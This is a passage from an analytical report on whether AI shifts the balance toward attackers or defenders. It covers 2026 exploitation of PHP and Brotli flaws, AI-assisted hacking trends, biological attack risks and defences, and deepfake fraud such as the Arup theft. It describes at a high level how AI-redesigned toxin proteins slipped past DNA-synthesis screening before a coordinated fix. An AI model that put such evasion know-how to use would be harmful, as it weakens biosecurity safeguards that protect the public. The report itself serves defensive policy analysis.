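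The last report is compatible with the earlier denials, which mostly concerned mass attacks. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Greig that some companies were describing targeted attacks by sophisticated groups, while others were counting crude attempts that could not succeed. There is therefore evidence of early attempts, a very large number of later ones and probably a few targeted break-ins, but not of the wave of mass hacking that many people had feared. No reliable estimate of the losses exists.

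An old defence helped. Most public exploits for PHP2Shell failed on normally configured servers because programs load at unpredictable memory addresses, a protection that also hinders worms. But this protection only delays attackers. VulnCheck's researchers developed a way round it within days, and Hutchins warned that attackers probably already had lists of vulnerable servers.

Those lists could remain useful for years. On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, partly because PHP no longer updates its older versions. The first repair was also incomplete, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November patches included a correction.

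### Node2Shell and the time left to patch

Node2Shell followed within days. The flaw was in Brotli, Google's free library for compressing data. Many programs include a copy of it, among them Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications.

Google's developers had fixed the flaw in Brotli's public code on 27 February 2026. They did not release a new version or issue a warning, so for almost eight months anyone could read the fix while most users remained exposed. An attacker who asked an AI model to look through recent changes for security fixes might have found the flaw, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

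Node.js disclosed the flaw on 21 October, the same day as the PHP patches. Five days later, the security firm ELLIO reported attacks using a public exploit that it had confirmed could work, according to *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026). The attacks came from an address that had also sent the most PHP2Shell attempts to OffSeq's decoys. After Brotli was fixed, many projects still had to add the corrected library to their own software before users could install it.

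*How Low Can You Go?*, by Google's security firm Mandiant (2024), put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. Verizon found that organisations typically needed far longer than five days to fix flaws already under attack, at 43 days. Mandiant's averages cover only flaws that attackers eventually used, so they do not describe the typical flaw, but they show that defenders had less and less time to patch well before AI agents could find and exploit flaws by themselves.

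Attacks can also grow quickly once a reliable method is public. CrowdSec recorded a 27-fold rise in the number of IP addresses attacking React2Shell between the second and sixth days. For PHP2Shell, new addresses peaked at 612 on the second day, then settled at about 130 a day. The lack of a reliable public exploit probably explains the difference better than fast patching does, since so few servers had the patch.

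### The wider rise in attacks

PHP2Shell and Node2Shell arrived during a broader increase in attacks by people using AI agents, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described on 24 November as "a marked rise" since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but the NCSC did not consider them a new kind of attack.

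Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times as many per day. PHP2Shell cannot explain the increase, because its details leaked after the count ended. Breach reports are better evidence of harm than counts of blocked requests, but they do not show how much each breach cost. People think many of the breaches involved AI, but this is hard to establish from a victim's records because a person and an AI agent can send identical commands.

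On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is stronger evidence of attempted attacks than of damage, since attackers may target a system without breaking into it.

Together, these accounts make it very likely that attacks increased in autumn 2026 and that AI contributed. They are not enough to estimate how much of the increase AI caused or to determine whether losses rose in proportion.

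### Which side AI helps

Researchers had disagreed about AI's effect before this rise. In his 2025 work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyberspace and nine for a defensive one, then asked how AI would change each. He found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so no single answer was possible for cyberspace as a whole.

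Caleb Withers of CNAS, a Washington think tank, was more worried. His *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warned that new AI capabilities could shift the balance towards offence, mainly by reducing the need for skilled labour. Complicated attacks used to require skilled people at many stages, and such people were in limited supply. If AI can do much of their work, attackers can run more operations at once, and less skilled criminals can attempt attacks that were previously beyond them.

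A third view is that attackers will gain at first and defenders in the long run, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model. The model leaves out another advantage for defenders, who can scan their own code before releasing it, when attackers usually cannot.

The events of 2026 fit parts of all three views. AI helped researchers prove that PHP had a serious flaw, and the proof pushed its developers to repair it, probably before most attackers knew of it. The NCSC's account supports the concern that AI gives attackers cheap labour. There is less evidence that the later defensive phase has begun. The seven additional flaws in November suggest that PHP still had many undiscovered ones, and Glasswing's repair backlog means that defenders in general were finding flaws much faster than they fixed them.

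The long-run view also depends on what happens to old systems. A company that scans all its new code and updates its servers automatically could become much safer, but a server running a version of PHP that is no longer maintained gains nothing from better patches for current versions. A single estimate of the offence-defence balance would hide this difference.

### Why some defenders fall behind

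*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Some are badly managed, but others have reasonably bet that nobody will bother to attack them.

AI could make that bet much worse. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $10,000 of a skilled criminal's time and has a 5 percent chance of producing a $100,000 ransom. The expected income is $5,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack has an expected profit of $4,000, even though the clinic is no easier to break into and no richer than before. (The figures are only an illustration.)

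The paper also warns that, as AI helps attackers develop exploits sooner, a slow organisation that catches up with today's best defenders may still be too slow. It would have to patch faster than those defenders do now, or rely on systems that limit the damage when an attacker gets in.

Giving these organisations their own AI agents would help only partly. *One does not simply defend agentically*, an NCSC post, treats defence as a problem of budgets and authority. An attacker can let an agent try many approaches and ignore most of the failures. But a hospital that lets an agent disconnect servers or change software might cut doctors off from patient records, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do and take responsibility for its mistakes. Somebody also has to pay to replace machines that no longer receive updates.

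PHP's developers faced both problems. They had no accepted way to choose between imperfect fixes, though they have since begun moving towards majority decisions. Once the danger was clear, the foundation's money let several people work on the repair full time. But its resources were still small for software used by most of the web, and Whittaker notes that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

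The NCSC also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Most victims therefore needed only existing measures, such as patching software promptly and restricting access to important systems, rather than AI defences or new inventions.

This makes the problem easier to solve, but solving it may still take time. WannaCry was also preventable, but many NHS trusts had not installed the patch. The NCSC's judgement also covers only detected attacks. The attackers most likely to defeat good practice, such as those who may have known about PHP2Shell before the leak, are also the most likely to go undetected.

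## Engineered pathogens and biological defence

Someone might deliberately release a dangerous virus or bacterium, perhaps after altering it to spread more easily or cause worse disease. Many analysts think that biology favours the attacker, partly because nobody can update human immune systems as quickly as a software company can patch millions of computers.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

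A contagious pathogen copies itself, much as the Slammer worm did, so the attacker pays only for the first infections, while the defender may have to protect everyone. Vaccinating everyone requires trials, factories and a delivery system. The cost-exchange ratio can therefore heavily favour the attacker. The US government alone committed roughly $18 billion to its programme for developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines.

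Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, estimated in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to follow the simplest published methods for assembling a virus. Techniques from leading laboratories had typically reached moderately skilled people, such as undergraduates, within about five years. Building a virus also requires nothing as scarce as enriched uranium.

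Esvelt also wrote that no one yet knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic if released. He considered this lack of knowledge the main barrier, and feared that well-meant research would remove it by identifying such viruses and publishing their genomes.

Practical skill may be a larger barrier than Esvelt allows. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a graduate-trained virologist, but its attacks with biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Esvelt cites the same cult as evidence that skill and murderous intent can coincide. Both readings are reasonable, and there are too few cases to settle the matter.

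The attacker's objective also matters. Esvelt considers pandemic pathogens useless to powerful states because a pandemic would eventually reach the country that started it. Deterrence can also restrain such states, but not a group that wants mass death for its own sake. Biology may therefore favour only a few attackers, though even one of them could do enormous harm.

### How fast vaccines can arrive

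Scientists developed vaccines for COVID-19 faster than for any earlier disease. The pandemic was not a deliberate attack, but the work on vaccines shows how long each stage of a response can take.

| Milestone | Date | Days after publication of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose of it | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
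| Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 18 December 2020 | 342 |
| Half the world's people have had at least one dose of a vaccine | Around October 2021 | About 650 |

Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took less than 1 percent of the time between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorisation. Trials took most of the rest, and delivery then took almost as long again. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

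Governments had reported about 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths by 8 December 2020, when Britain began vaccinating the public. The World Health Organization later estimated the full toll at about 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. Most of these deaths therefore came after the first vaccines existed.

Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates 14.4 million based on reported deaths and 19.8 million based on excess deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated only about 2.5 million up to October 2024, partly because they assumed that infections were less deadly. Watson's figures are probably too high, since people would have taken more precautions without vaccines. But even on the lowest estimate, vaccines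 saved millions of lives despite arriving late.

The G7 countries now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of sequencing a new pandemic virus. How much this would help depends on how fast the virus spreads. If infections double every T days, they multiply by 2^(t/T) in t days. The table below assumes 1,000 infections on the day scientists publish the genome and unchecked growth afterwards.

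| Doubling time | Infections on day 100 | Infections on day 200 | Infections on day 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 7 days | 20 million | Everyone | Everyone |
| 14 days | 141,000 | 20 million | Everyone |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 102,000 | 2 million |

("Everyone" means that the formula gives more than the world's population. Real epidemics slow down before that, as fewer people remain to infect.)

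If infections double every three days, a vaccine that takes 100 days to develop comes too late for nearly everyone. The same vaccine could prevent almost all infections if they double every 14 days, but one that took 330 days, about as long as the first COVID-19 vaccines, would prevent few. These times don't include delivery. If delivery takes another 100 days, the column for day 200 applies to a vaccine that is ready on day 100.

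Omicron, a fast-spreading variant of the COVID-19 virus, came close to the worst case. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced it, Omicron had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. Lockdowns and other precautions slowed the spread of the original virus. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates that having vaccines within 100 days would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths. A fast vaccine is therefore most valuable when other measures have already slowed the disease.

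Support for developing vaccines quickly has become less secure. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The department argued that other types of vaccine protect better against respiratory viruses, but Moderna used mRNA to design a vaccine in two days.

### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders can also gain time by making dangerous pathogens harder to build. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers check who the customer is and compare each order with a list of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff can then investigate a suspicious order before shipping it.

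The software works well on known sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a test set without telling them which sequences were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool detected more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern.

AI can weaken this protection by redesigning a protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar. A team led by Microsoft scientists used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, and ran them through the suppliers' screening software. The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). One tool caught only about 23 percent of the variants (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*).

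The researchers then handled the weakness as security researchers handle a zero-day, working confidentially with suppliers and software developers for ten months. The patch went to DNA companies around the world before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025 (Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*). After the upgrades, the tools caught an average of 72 percent of all variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports an average of 97 percent for the variants most likely to work like the original protein. The second figure matters more because a variant that doesn't work is harmless.

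Nobody made any of these proteins, so the researchers had to predict which would work. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, considered the risk serious but said that getting from a design to enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Attempts also seem to be very rare. Science News reported that James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told a press briefing on the study that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. This is reassuring, but it means the number of orders stopped is weak evidence of how well screening would work against a determined attacker.

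The larger weakness is that some suppliers do not screen at all. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 percent screen and nine in ten of those would catch a dangerous order. Someone who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72 percent of the time, but someone who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them and never be caught. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep such buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

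On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. NIST will test the screening software, and the FBI or other authorities will receive reports of flagged orders. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

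According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy's main gap is that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Those suppliers also avoid the cost of screening. A future president could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own rules, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

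Screening software is cheap, and at least one good tool is free. Suppliers spend more on checking customers and investigating flagged orders. Esvelt estimated that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, but no one has measured this. Monrad and colleagues warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of new laboratory techniques. They also warn that AI agents may have made many current procedures inadequate unless they are upgraded. They are willing to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust.

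### Early warning from wastewater

If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means facing one-eighth as many infections. Hospitals may miss the early stages, especially if a disease takes a long time to cause symptoms. But infected people shed genetic material from the pathogen, and much of it ends up in sewage.

Most wastewater monitoring looks for particular pathogens. Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022), in *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission*, detected new COVID-19 variants in San Diego up to 14 days before tests on patients did, but they already knew which virus to look for. Someone who engineered a pathogen might choose one that this monitoring doesn't cover.

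Untargeted sequencing avoids this problem by reading all kinds of genetic material in a sample. Software then searches for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Esvelt argues that no attacker could evade such a system, because a pathogen has to spread exponentially at some stage to cause a pandemic. However, the system is less sensitive than a targeted test, because most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless microbes. A fast-spreading disease could infect many people before its signal became clear.

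Esvelt estimated that the United States could monitor all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at major airports around the world might cost only tens of millions. Existing programmes are much smaller. SecureBio, a non-profit Esvelt co-founded, runs untargeted sequencing at some American sites, but the national system mainly tracks known diseases. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut that system's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

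An alarm also achieves nothing by itself. Health officials have to believe it, and they need something useful to do before a vaccine exists.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

One possible defence is to give essential workers equipment that keeps the pathogen out. Esvelt worries most that in a very deadly pandemic, people would stop going to work, and supplies of food, water and power would fail. He estimates that just over 10 percent of Americans work in health care, law enforcement and the other industries that keep people alive.

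He proposes giving them powered respirators, which use a battery-driven pump to blow filtered air into a mask. He roughly calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a good respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six. That might still be enough to infect someone, so he suggests adding germicidal lights inside the device. The respirator would also have to be comfortable enough to wear all day and safe to take off.

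Trials of masks have found much smaller effects than this, because people don't wear masks all the time and ordinary masks leak. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a trial with more than 340,000 adults in Bangladesh. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. The trial measured the effect of a public campaign, so it does not show how well a good respirator would protect a worker.

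Equipping 34 million American workers with respirators at an assumed price of $500 each would cost $17 billion, about as much as the government's vaccine programme. In 2022 Esvelt judged that even the best-prepared countries did not have enough equipment for most key workers. No government appears to have bought respirators on this scale since.

Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to wear protective equipment. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light damages microbes so they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers shield the lamps or point them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, may be safe to shine directly on people, because the skin's outer layer of dead cells and the surface of the eye absorb most of it.

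Far-ultraviolet light inactivates airborne pathogens very well in laboratories. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously sprayed bacteria into a chamber, and the lamps cut the number of live airborne bacteria by more than 98 percent. The main drawbacks are that the lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, and that there is less evidence about exposure over many years.

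Showing that lamps prevent infections is harder, because people also catch diseases in places without lamps. In an early experiment in Philadelphia schools, classrooms with conventional ultraviolet lamps had far fewer measles cases. Later school trials had weaker results, possibly because children infected one another on buses. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes. The main comparison showed no significant difference in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis showed about 12 percent fewer with the lamps. These trials put lamps in only some rooms, so their mixed results may underestimate the effect of cleaning the air almost everywhere people meet.

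Far-ultraviolet lamps remain a niche product in 2026. Installing them widely would be expensive because there are so many indoor spaces. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard in 2023 for controlling infectious particles in buildings, but it is voluntary unless a government or building owner adopts it. As with software patches, building owners bear the cost while much of the benefit goes to other people.

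### How AI affects each side

The strongest evidence that AI could help attackers comes from tests of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Such practical advice used to come mostly from experienced colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

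Specialised biological models have fewer protections. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Researchers have used such a model to design a working virus, though the virus infects only bacteria.

It is less clear whether this knowledge helps people in a laboratory. Early trials found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used now-outdated models. A later Anthropic trial found that a model without safeguards helped substantially with planning tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt harmless, hands-on laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest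 benefit is possible.

That trial, which took place in mid-2025, is good evidence that lack of knowledge was not the only barrier for novices at the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about today's models. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills and might gain more from a model that can plan and analyse experiments.

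AI also helps defenders. Bengio and colleagues expect it to improve the detection of pathogens and the development of vaccines and drugs. The same kind of software that disguised toxins in the Microsoft study can design proteins that neutralise snake venom. But designing a COVID-19 vaccine took only two days, so AI can save little time by speeding up design. It could save much more by helping researchers choose candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

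Physical work limits both sides, but probably limits defenders more. Vaccine makers have to prove that their product is safe and then deliver billions of doses, while an attacker needs neither regulatory approval nor a large factory. If AI makes knowledge easier to get while physical work stays slow, attackers are likely to benefit sooner, unless defenders have already built protections that don't depend on identifying the pathogen.

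### Defences that work against any pathogen

Defences such as filters are the main reason to think the balance could shift towards defence. An attacker might engineer a virus to resist a particular vaccine, or find a sequence that is missing from a screening list. Designing a virus that passes through a good filter is much harder, and filters work just as well against new diseases. Defenders can also install them years in advance, which avoids the delays of trials and emergency production.

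General defences can stop an epidemic without being perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If three independent measures each reduce transmission by 30 percent, that number falls to 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.86. The outbreak then shrinks, because each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. For a disease as contagious as measles, where one person might infect 15 others, the same measures would only reduce the number to about 5. Four measures that each halved transmission would bring it just below 1.

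Protecting a few buildings leaves people exposed elsewhere, such as children on school buses, but each further building protected closes some of the remaining gaps. This is a biological version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive saturation. Esvelt thinks that early warning, respirators and germicidal light could together make a country almost immune to biological attacks. If so, these defences might also deter attackers. He argues that people who want mass death can be deterred only if they are convinced that every attack open to them would fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to American policy.

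However, the measures may not be independent. Filters and ultraviolet lamps both act mainly on the air, so neither would do much against a disease spread by food or insects. Respirators also fail if people take them off to eat together.

Protecting everyone completely would also be very expensive. The researcher Carl Shulman guessed that some rich countries, given years of warning, could enable their people to live and work under the conditions of the highest-security laboratories, but only by devoting most of their economic output to the task, as in the Second World War. No country would do that because of a speculative risk.

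Esvelt's plan is far cheaper because it protects essential workers first and reduces transmission for everyone else. Cleaner air could also prevent some colds and influenza every winter, which gives building owners and governments a reason to pay for it even if no attack comes. Supporters of differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, often favour such measures for this reason. But most of the equipment has not been installed yet, and some, including a respirator that meets Esvelt's requirements, may still need to be developed.

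## AI impersonation, fraud and forged media

Some of the best defences against impersonation work even when nobody can spot the fake, just as a good filter removes a virus from the air whether or not anyone has identified it. AI can imitate a person's face, voice and writing well enough to fool colleagues, so a finance worker who gets an urgent call ordering a transfer may not be able to tell whether the caller is real. But the worker can hang up and check the order by ringing the boss on a number already on file.

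### The Arup theft

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, Dezeen reports, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Police said the criminals had used video and audio from YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

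The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. Fortune (2024) puts the total at $25.6 million. The fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters.

According to MyJoyOnline, Arup said that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, so no software patch would have prevented the fraud. Checking with headquarters before the first transfer probably would have prevented it. The employee had some reason to trust the order because several people seemed to confirm it, but the criminals had faked them all.

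### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts losses that people reported to the bureau's internet crime centre, and for 2025 it lists complaints that mention AI separately. The last column is calculated from the report's figures.

| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
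| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The Arup case most closely resembles business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to divert a payment. One theft of that size would nearly equal a year of AI-related losses in this category. Victims reported only about $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, which include calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble.

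These shares could be too low because, as the FBI warns, many victims don't realise AI was involved. They could also be too high, because a complaint may mention AI only because the criminal was selling a fake AI investment, and some scams that used AI would have worked without it. The figures therefore measure how often victims noticed or mentioned AI, not how much money AI caused people to lose.

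In an estimate meant to include unreported crimes, the Consumer Federation of America put total losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Because the estimate builds on the FBI's data, it isn't independent evidence about AI's share of the losses.

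British fraud figures don't separate out cases involving AI, but they show growth in authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making the transfer. Losses rose 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Payment Expert (2026). In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, 22 percent more than a year earlier, while losses from unauthorised payments fell slightly (Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)). UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says AI has lowered the barrier to entry for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. This is plausible, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm it.

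### Detecting fakes

Detection software looks for traces that a generator leaves, such as odd textures or a mismatch between lips and sound. Developers train it on known fakes, so it tends to do worse on fakes from generators not represented in its training data. In a 2020 Facebook contest, the best entry was right about 83 percent of the time on the public test videos and 65 percent on a hidden set.

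Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online during 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the detectors scored 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than in earlier laboratory tests. A drop of that size would take a near-perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both improved since, so the exact numbers are out of date, but detectors still have to keep up with each new generator.

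Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one video call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95 percent of fakes but also flags 1 percent of genuine calls. In a million calls, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 99 percent of its warnings are wrong. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Detectors are more useful when someone already has reason to be suspicious and time to investigate, as a newsroom does with an anonymous video.

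### Signed records of origin

Honest sources can mark their media as genuine, as an alternative to detecting fakes. The main standard for this comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that supports the standard records where a file came from and how it has changed. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the hash no longer matches its contents.

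A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. The picture can still be misleading, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake. Keys and cameras can also fail. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't taken.

A missing record of a file's origin proves very little at present, because most cameras don't create one, screenshots discard it, and many websites remove it. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

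A missing record is stronger evidence of forgery when more honest people use the system. Suppose 1 percent of videos are fake and no fake carries a valid record. If 10 percent of genuine videos have one, a video without a record has a 1.1 percent chance of being fake. If 99 percent of genuine videos have one, the chance is about 50 percent. A newspaper can already use signed records to vouch for its own pictures, but a missing record will not be strong evidence of forgery until almost everyone uses them.

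The European Union has made some marking compulsory. Under its AI Act, companies that provide generators must add machine-readable marks to the output, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but under a deal that EU lawmakers reached in May, providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It is too early to measure the effect, but the law will probably influence companies much more than criminals, who can use an open-weight model and leave out the marks.

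### Call-backs and delays

Ringing back on a known number moves the conversation to a channel that the criminal probably doesn't control. Requiring a second person to approve large payments also helps, but only if that person checks the request independently. If a second approver had joined the Arup call, the same deepfakes might have fooled them too. Criminals often demand secrecy or haste to prevent such checks, so a company has to make the checks routine and tell staff that nobody, including the chief executive, may waive them. The checks take staff time but little money, although nobody seems to have measured how much fraud they prevent.

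Delays give victims and banks time to notice a fraud before the money disappears. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than the usual limit. In the United States, an FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money after a transfer. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent. In one case, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to an account that the team had flagged a month earlier over another theft. The receiving bank queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it.

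The 58 percent applies only to cases in which the team attempted a freeze. It froze money equal to about 3 percent of all losses reported that year. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, where often no bank can stop the payment. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, so banks need a reason to use them.

### Making banks pay

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and applies to domestic bank transfers. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. In Bernardi and colleagues' framework reimbursement is a remedy, but it also gives banks a reason to invest in defence. The receiving bank's share matters especially, because that bank is the one that can spot and close the accounts criminals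 use to collect money. (The rule would not have helped Arup, which was far too large and was paying from Hong Kong.)

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023:

- The value of scams fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year.
- The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 percent.
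- Payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and related work.

On these figures, the fall in fraud was worth £17–29 million a year more than the extra costs. One firm said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new fraud controls, which included software to hold risky payments. Its losses were about 50 percent below its forecast.

The rule covered every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and relied partly on the finding that firms with the worst fraud rates improved most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23 percent. This fits the theory that the firms losing the most to fraud did the most to reduce it, but some of the worst performers would probably have improved anyway, since an unusually bad year tends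 to be followed by a more ordinary one. The interviews with firms make it likely that the rule contributed to the fall, but not that it caused all of it.

Some criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses through international transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Even if the rule caused all of that increase, the extra losses would offset only about half of the £73 million reduction.

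Customers might also become careless if they expect a refund, as Peltzman thought drivers did when cars became safer. The payments regulator, PSR (2026), reports that firms rejected only 3 percent of claims on the ground that the customer had taken too little care. This is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, because firms told Frontier Economics they found it hard to reject claims for this reason. A better explanation for the lack of any visible change in customers' behaviour is that only 24 percent of consumers knew the rule existed.

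The evaluation is harder to reconcile with UK Finance's rising totals. Frontier Economics dates each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many claims in the 2025 totals came from scams that predated the rule. Such delays are a weaker explanation for the 25 percent rise in APP cases in the first half of 2026. About 69 percent of the cases in that period were purchase scams, which victims usually notice when the goods fail to arrive.

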